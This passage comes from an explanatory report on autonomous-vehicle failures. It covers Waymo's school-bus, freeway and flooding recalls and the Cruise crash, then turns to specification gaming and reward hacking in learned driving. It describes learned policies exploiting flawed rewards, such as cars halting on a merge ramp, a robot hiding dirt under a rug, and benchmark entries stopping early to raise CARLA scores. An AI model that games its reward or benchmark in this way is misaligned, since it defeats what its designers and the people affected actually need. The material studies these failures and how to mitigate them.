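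The school-bus fault passes all three tests, at least on Waymo's account. The car had the information it needed, because it was already stopping for the bus. It moved off because it ranked clearing the way above staying stopped, and with the reverse ranking it would have stayed put.

The bus's active signals were reason enough for the car to stay stopped, whatever it predicted about the bus. The car wrongly predicted that the bus, which was unloading children, was waiting for it to move. Correcting that prediction would have stopped the behaviour, but it would have left the wrong ranking in place, and another mistaken prediction could have caused the same error. Waymo also describes the remedy as a change in ranking, saying that the updated software no longer puts moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

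Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. It acknowledged that driving past a stopped school bus may carry more risk than waiting, but pointed out that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working. This reduces the risk, because a car that moves off too early can still brake for a child it detects, but it helps less when a child walks out from behind the bus. A car travelling at 24 km/h needs 3.7 metres to stop even if it immediately brakes at 6 m/s², so it would hit a child who stepped out three metres ahead. The law requires drivers to stay stopped so that a child's safety does not depend on a driver's reactions.

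The first event that Waymo has linked to the fault was also on 22 September. Waymo's monitoring found a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then carried on. The filing gives no location, but the car in Atlanta stopped, so this may be a separate event. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the fix reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

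Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year. The two counts measure different things, because not every incident leads to a citation, and a car can pass a school bus for reasons other than the one in the recall.

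### After the school-bus fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it considered its recent software changes sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses, and in at least one case the cause seems to have been different.

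NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

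Re-ranking the two rules in the table would not have helped in this incident, because the car lacked a piece of information and received a wrong answer when it requested it. How much authority the remote assistant should have is still a question of priority. If the car had been required to wait until its own sensors showed the arms folded away, whatever the assistant replied, it would have stayed stopped. But the same rule would leave a car stranded behind a parked bus that its software had misread, with no human able to release it.

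On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

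Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The blog adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

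Neither NHTSA's count nor Waymo's figure shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If a fleet had ten incidents a month for two months and then two a month for a year, the rate would have dropped by 80%, yet 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the fix. NHTSA's count therefore shows that the fix did not end the violations, but the rate may still have fallen sharply. Waymo's figure is also weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

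To tell whether the priority error persisted, the causes of the later incidents matter more than their number. If those incidents resemble the one on 12 January, the re-ranking may have worked as intended while other faults remained. Evidence that NHTSA requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) could show this. The agency asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with an explanation of the decision. It also asked what criteria the software and remote assistants use to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

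### Freeway work zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo listed these 13 events in its filing for recall 26E035, which it submitted in June and amended in July, and said it had also considered other events. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

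Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or did not recognise that they were entering a construction zone. Waymo attributed the six Phoenix events to the cars not recognising the closure signs. No ranking of objectives would have prevented those recognition failures. For the seven Bay Area events, Waymo left both causes open and did not identify the other hazards or say how many of the cars had recognised the zone.

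A hypothetical planner shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose staying in the open lane brings the car too close to a slowing lorry, which carries a penalty of 50 points, and entering a construction zone carries a penalty of 30. The planner steers between the cones. This is a priority error, and raising the zone penalty to 100 corrects it. But if the software doesn't recognise the zone, the planner applies no zone penalty and treats the coned-off lane as an empty one, so raising the penalty has no effect.

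Many cases may fall between these two. If the planner multiplies the 100-point penalty by the software's confidence that the zone is there, 20% confidence reduces the penalty to 20 points, and the car still drives through the cones. Engineers could improve recognition so that confidence rises to 60%, or they could triple the original penalty. Either change gives a penalty of 60 points, which is enough to keep the car out. "And/or" could therefore accurately describe a single fault in this kind of planner.

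Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". It also slowed the car whenever the car might be in a zone, which limits the harm from either a recognition error or a priority error. Waymo added better responses to emergency vehicles in construction zones, more help from remote staff and better information about planned closures. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, even a complete success would not have shown whether recognition or priority had been the main problem.

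#### New entries in October and November

The changes did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but later accounts of the recall filing put it on the 9th.

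About a day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that it was working with the state to resume freeway service and that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other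 markets to evaluate its performance.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes. It reported no related collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

The thin public evidence suggests that the later entries were mainly recognition failures. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins attributes the words to the DMV but links them to the recall filing. The quoted phrase puts recognition first and does not mention the competing hazards named in June. Waymo had also raised the priority of construction zones by then, so if that change worked as described, any remaining failures would more likely come from recognition. But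 the increase may have been too small, or it may not have applied to lanes closed for other reasons. "Failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognised a closed lane and entered it anyway.

The incident with the highway patrol is even harder to classify. The software may have ranked progress above following the officers, or it may have treated their vehicles as ordinary slow traffic to overtake. The car's movements would look the same on video in either case.

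A second recall filed on the same day involved manual traffic control, where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. This suggests the problem was missing information, although a rule that kept the last instruction in force until the officer reappeared might also have helped. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

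### A flooded lane

Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 involved an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road it could not safely cross on 20 April. The speed limit there was 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed but kept going.

The car had enough information to justify stopping, so a failure to detect the water cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike in the school bus cases, Waymo does not name an objective that outweighed caution. The designers may have worried that a car stopped on a fast road would be hit from behind, which would make this a priority error. Or the software may have had no instruction to stop for water on such roads, or required more certainty before stopping. The filing does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

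Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding while it developed a permanent fix. This was a sensible precaution, but it only changed where and when the cars could drive, so it does not show how a car would behave if it reached deep water anyway.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right, but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She was injured but survived.

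An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. The side of the road is often a better place for this than a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars pulled over or stayed put after a collision depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this crash, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over.

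According to Carrier Management (2024), an outside analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together, these errors led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop.

The crash therefore fails the information test. The software had not registered that the pedestrian was under the car, and pulling over was the response its designers intended for the kind of collision it had wrongly identified. Cruise had not ranked clearing the lane above the safety of someone known to be under the car.

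The designers still had to decide what the car should do when it was unsure. The threshold formula for braking applies here too. If driving over a person is 999 times as harmful as blocking a lane, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is under or against it is above 0.1%. The Cruise car misjudged the side of the impact, but it might still have stayed stopped if it had followed a rule not to move after hitting a person until it had located them.

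That rule would have worked only if the software had detected that the car hit a person. Cruise did not disclose in its filing whether the software calculated a probability of this, or what it was, so we cannot tell whether the car had enough evidence for a more cautious ordering to make a difference. Cruise stated that the car would have remained stationary with its updated software, but that could be because the update improved the classification of impacts or changed the default response.

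Exponent's analysis was part of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) released through California's utilities regulator. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors. It reviewed what Cruise had told regulators about the crash and explicitly left the safety of the cars to engineering specialists. In a commentary published by Stanford, Smith (2024) points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. These limits affect the findings on disclosure more than Exponent's technical explanation, which matches the recall filing.

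NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 without producing a competing explanation. Its *Automated Driving System* (2025) cites Cruise's recall and the fact that the company no longer had cars on public roads as reasons for the closure. The investigation found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision.

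### Waymo's crash record

None of the school-bus incidents covered by Waymo's recall involved a collision, and Waymo reported none from the closed-lane incidents in October and November, so these incidents would not add to its crash rate. The company's overall record is good, and Rivers cites its claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

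Peer-reviewed studies also find large reductions in injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, and significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo employees led the study and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

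*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims instead. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no liability claims for injuries, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. It had 0.78 liability claims for property damage per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The researchers came from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo. Liability claims leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault, so they measure something different from the crash reports. Waymo did better than human drivers on both measures, which is reassuring.

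These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars handle the common conflicts on city streets well. They are weaker evidence about the problems behind the recalls, because the larger study's data end in January 2025, before the software release that caused the school-bus fault and before the freeway incidents of 2026.

A low crash rate can also hide a serious fault that rarely causes harm. Cruise estimated that its cars' post-crash behaviour could create a risk of serious injury in one collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has one, a reduction of 95%. If a fault adds one more, the fleet still has 90% fewer than the humans, even though half of its serious crashes come from that fault. If the fault causes a serious crash every 10 million miles, it adds ten, and the reduction shrinks to 45%.

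To find such faults, investigators need to measure how often the car fails in the situation where its objectives conflict. At two million miles a week, Waymo's 12 school-bus citations work out to about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let investigators calculate a failure rate per encounter. A fair comparison with human drivers would require the same rate for them. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles passed it too.

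## Specification gaming in learned driving and control

In the school-bus recall, Waymo's cars followed the ranking of objectives in their software, but the ranking was wrong. Software that learns by trial and error can also fail by finding behaviour that scores well but is useless or dangerous as driving. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but does not achieve the outcome its designers wanted.

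Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another of their examples, a boat-racing game gave points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the learned player circled around hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Both learning algorithms worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues argue that precise objectives matter more as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

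Researchers had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 cases of unexpected behaviour, some useful discoveries and others exploits. It concludes that such surprises are still common and that large models trained on internet data can make the failures worse.

### Gaming and priority errors

Specification gaming requires an optimiser, which is any process that tries many options and keeps the ones that score well. It can be a learning algorithm, an automatic search or a team of engineers. A priority error can exist without an optimiser. For example, Uber's engineers wrote the one-second braking delay into the software by hand. Correcting a wrong ranking in fixed code removes the priority error, but a learning algorithm may find another loophole after one is closed.

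The distinction is harder to draw when an optimiser sets the priorities. The invented planner from earlier adds 2 points for each second of delay and 10 for passing a cyclist with less than a metre to spare, so the car waits up to five seconds. Suppose a program tunes the 10-point penalty to get the best score on a benchmark that counts collisions and journey time but not close passes. The simulated cyclists always ride straight, so close passes cause no collisions and shorten the journey. The program settles on a penalty of 1, and the car waits only half a second before squeezing past.

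This case involves both faults. The tuning program gamed the benchmark, and the resulting planner has a priority error, because it has the cyclist's position and would have waited under the old penalty. Restoring the penalty to 10 by hand fixes the car, but the next tuning run will undo the fix unless the benchmark also counts close passes.

Engineers judge controller settings by benchmark scores. *Tuning the feedback controller gains* (2024), for example, evaluates driving with a score from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A reward can also contain a questionable priority before training starts. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward in CARLA's original paper weighted collision damage at 0.00002 and each metre of progress at 1.

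### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the algorithm actually maximises. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ for which

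J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂)

Switching from π₂ to π₁ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's preferences, so it is unhackable.

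That holds only while the robot's choices are fixed in advance. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, cleaning the attic one time in ten has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.1 each, while always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. This result still holds when the policies are limited to those that do well on the proxy.

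Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues' original theorem guaranteed one whenever at least two policies on the list behaved differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. If there are only two policies and one scores higher on the true reward, a proxy can rank them in the same order, in the opposite order or equally, and none of these gives a new and useful proxy. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one straight line.

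The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions. But steering and braking vary continuously, and learned policies often choose actions probabilistically, so a simplified driving reward will almost always be hackable.

A reward is hackable if, somewhere among the possible policies, switching from one to another would raise the reward but make the real outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues point out that training may never find such a switch, and that some disagreements between the reward and the real goal are harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes could in theory do something far more valuable that scores badly on dishes, but it is very unlikely to find it. The theory shows that no shortcut for writing rewards is perfectly safe, but it doesn't predict how often training goes wrong.

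### The car that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. In the best-known task, cars on a slip road merge onto a busy highway. A learned policy controls the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

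The true reward favored short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a reasonable substitute. Policies with small neural networks merged and slightly slowed the highway traffic. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

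Suppose 20 cars are making a one-kilometre trip. If the last car merges, all 20 average 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds each. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 m/s, counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car waits ten minutes before it merges, the average trip time rises from 50 to 70 seconds.

The team tried four flawed rewards in traffic simulations.

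| Type of flaw | Change to the reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, including all three in traffic, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so the drop would have been hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities, because a larger network is not always more capable. When they gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

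These findings come from small networks and rewards that the researchers designed to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The ramp task was also an extreme case, because its proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward, while most of the proxies were positively correlated with it. Policies also exploited proxies with a strong positive correlation, which may be more worrying.

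Some of the other tasks seem to involve disagreements about priorities more than loopholes. In one, a policy that gives insulin to a simulated patient lowers the medical risk but makes treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because a poorer patient might prefer the cheaper treatment. The policy achieved the reward's purpose, but the reward left out the cost of treatment.

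The team also tested whether software could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On the ramp task, the best of three detectors had a 71% chance of giving a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same detector, that chance was only 57% when the flaw lay in measuring speed near the merge.

### Stopping early in CARLA

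CARLA also runs a public leaderboard for driving software. Under its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a route's score was the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty that started at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the penalty by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light the car ran by 0.7.

Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. After two kilometres it has completed 20% of the route, and its score is 20 × 0.6² = 7.2. If it finishes the route, its score is 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6. The car therefore scores about twelve times as much if it stops after two kilometres. To end the route there, it only has to stand still, since the simulator shuts down a route after 180 seconds without any action. The penalty for driving too slowly applied only each time a car completed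 a quarter of the route, so this car avoids it by stopping at 20%.

If p is the average penalty per kilometre, the score after d kilometres is proportional to d × p^d, which is highest at

d = −1/ln p

The best stopping point therefore depends on how often the car commits infractions, not on the length of the route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) estimated p at 0.43 for their own driving model, which gives a stopping point of 1.18 km. Routes in that benchmark averaged over 10 km. If vehicle collisions are a car's only infractions, finishing a route of that length is the best choice only when the car goes more than about 5 km between collisions.

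The team tested the effect on one version of the model. When it drove as far as it could, it completed 69% of the distance on average and scored 0.96 out of 100. Stopping after about a kilometre raised its score to 5.10, although it completed only 11% of the distance and its driving had not improved. *CarLLaVA* (2024), a competing system, also stopped after a set distance, but only once the steering was nearly straight, to avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection where other vehicles might hit it.

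Both teams openly described what they were doing, and Zimmerlin and colleagues complained that the scoring rules forced them to do it. They argue that every good entry used some form of early stopping, explicitly or implicitly, and cite as evidence that none completed more than about 18% of the course. This is weaker evidence than the teams' own descriptions, because a car that gets stuck also fails to finish.

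Research teams did the optimising here. The driving networks had learned by imitating a rule-based driver, and the teams added the stopping rule afterwards. An algorithm trained with the same score as its reward would have had the same incentive, and what it learned might have gone unexplained.

In March 2025, CARLA changed the penalty. CARLA said that participants were trying to find the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

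P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The table shows both scores for the car that hits a vehicle every kilometre.

| Distance driven | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the new formula the score keeps rising, so this car should finish. But the incentive to stop disappears only when infractions come at a steady rate. If a car drives nine kilometres without an infraction and is then likely to hit a vehicle at the final junction, it scores 90 by stopping before the junction and 59 by finishing with one collision.

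Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying the percentage completed by the average penalty per kilometre instead. With one vehicle collision in ten kilometres, that average is 0.95, so the car would score 95 for finishing and 90 for stopping. However, a single serious collision has little effect on the score of a long, otherwise clean drive.

Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tested a related version of Zimmerlin's model under the new formula, without early stopping. The model scored 4.4 out of 100 and had 1.6 collisions per kilometre. Zimmerlin's team had reported 84 out of 100 on a different benchmark with routes of only about 150 metres. Such short routes give almost no reason to stop early, but they also can't test whether a car drives well over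 long distances.

### Penalising a known exploit

One remedy is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of unwanted behaviour low. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a simple version with a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward depends on a cheap sensor that counts the squares that look clean.

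The first robot learned to hide dirt and reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 without delivering any to the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt and still carrying it at the end. The new robot had the same sensor score, hid nothing, and delivered two of the four pieces.

In this small world, the cost measures the loophole exactly:

squares cleared = pieces delivered + cost

The second robot cleared three squares and delivered two pieces. Its cost was 1 because it ended the run still carrying a piece. If a hard constraint limited the cost to 1, any robot that cleared three squares would have to deliver at least two pieces. Osei used a penalty instead, so the experiment did not guarantee this.

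The penalty may not account for all of the second robot's improvement, because Osei also trained that robot on 20 recorded examples of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote these examples, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level. Osei tested only one layout and does not claim that the result transfers to others.

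The exact equation was possible because there were only a few ways to make a square look clean, and Osei knew them all. In the ramp task, a designer could penalise standing still, but the policy might then creep forward at walking pace. The method works well only for exploits that engineers have already seen.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

If engineers can't list the exploits, they can try to keep the learned policy near behaviour they already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated while that policy is in control. The correlation can break down in situations the reference policy rarely enters. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their driving gives no evidence that average speed is still a good measure when someone does. The method therefore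 subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the new policy departs from the reference.

This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under it, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a similar approach but keeps the older definition, restricting the set of policies to the reference and the best policy under the repaired reward. It proves under its assumptions that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable for that pair.

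Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every true reward that would have the assumed correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true reward is one of these, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²)

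Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and D measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in the situations it enters and the actions it takes. The formula measures each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy.

Suppose a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy and has a D of 2. If r is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. If r is 0.3, the lower bound falls to −0.65, so the policy could be considerably worse than the reference policy. A weak proxy therefore justifies only small departures from the reference policy.

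Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including the ramp task with average speed in place of commute time. Their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's and varied less when the assumed correlation changed, but were only competitive on the true reward. This is a good result for a method meant to guard against bad outcomes, though the main measure of success was also the quantity the method optimises.

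The earlier method had also let some policies enter situations that the reference policy never entered. A separate network estimates how far a policy differs from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier training had left this network inaccurate, and that training it for longer reduced the problem.

The biggest difficulty is choosing r, since nobody can calculate a correlation with an unknown true reward. For the ramp task, the team tried several values and kept 0.3, which gave the best worst-case return. The guarantee is also of no use in situations that are absent from the reference driving, and a car must handle some of those, such as a person lying in the road.

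### Learning from ranked objectives

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy by ranking its objectives instead of adding them together. Safety (collisions and leaving the road) comes first, followed by risk (close calls), lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, the neural network separately estimates the range of future rewards that each action could lead to.

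To choose an action, the software first removes any action that is clearly less safe than another. It then compares the remaining actions on risk and continues down the list of objectives. During training, the network learns its predictions for the lower objectives only from actions that pass the higher ones. Like some of the lexicographic planners described earlier, the method ignores differences smaller than a set tolerance.

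The policies were tested in CARLA at three intersections that had no traffic lights and did not appear in training. The comparison policy learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
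| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

The ranked policy was better throughout, but it still crashed in more than a third of the runs in the heaviest traffic. Much of the improvement depended on the tolerance. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the collision rate in heavy traffic to 51.2%, barely below the weighted sum's rate. Keeping the objectives separate does not help if the software combines them to choose an action. Another version, which made separate predictions but averaged them at that point, crashed in 60.4% of runs.

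A ranking stops the policy from trading a clear loss of safety for progress, so it should help when an objective has the wrong weight. It can't correct an objective that measures the wrong thing. For example, if the progress objective were the average speed of all traffic, a ranked policy could still stop on the ramp, as long as stopping there was no worse for safety, risk or lane keeping. The experiment compared driving results and did not test for loopholes, so it provides at most indirect evidence that ranking prevents gaming.

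### From simulators to roads

The basic mechanism should carry over to real vehicles, because any strong optimiser favours behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designers thought of it. But the failure rates measured in a 25-square grid or a simulated merge are unlikely to carry over, because they depend on the reward, the size of the network and the simulated traffic, all of which differ in a commercial system.

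Some exploits depend on the simulator. In an aircraft game, one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, some policies used a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is a false assumption in the design, which can also exist outside a simulator. For example, the simulated drivers in the ramp task slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A policy trained among them could learn that cutting in is safe because the driver behind will brake, but a real driver who is looking at a phone may not brake in time.

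More realistic simulators reduce this risk but may not remove it. Some simulators are learned models of how the world behaves, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result to errors in such models. A useful unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist when the list of policies is finite, but the paper's theory has no equivalent guarantee for learned models.

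Obvious exploits, such as never merging, are unlikely to reach the public because any test drive would reveal them. Subtler ones, such as leaving slightly too little room for cyclists, are harder to notice. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

No public explanation of the Uber, Cruise and Waymo failures describes a policy exploiting its reward, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Waymo trains its driving model partly with rewards in simulation, and its recall filings describe what the cars did without explaining how they learned to do it. If a policy had learned to enter closed lanes because simulated construction zones contained no workers, a filing could accurately describe the result as inappropriate prioritisation.

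## Should avoiding collisions always come first?

After a crash like the one in Tempe, an obvious remedy is to rank avoiding collisions above every other objective, so that no badly chosen weight can trade safety for a faster trip. The case for this ranking has four premises:

1. A collision is worse than failing at any other objective.
2. A strict ranking expresses this correctly.
3. The machine can tell which action will avoid the collision.
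4. A machine with this ranking remains usable.

All four hold in most ordinary traffic, but each has exceptions. Given those exceptions, only a narrower rule holds: a car should not take a significant risk of seriously hurting someone to save time or give a smoother ride.

### Is a collision worse than any other failure?

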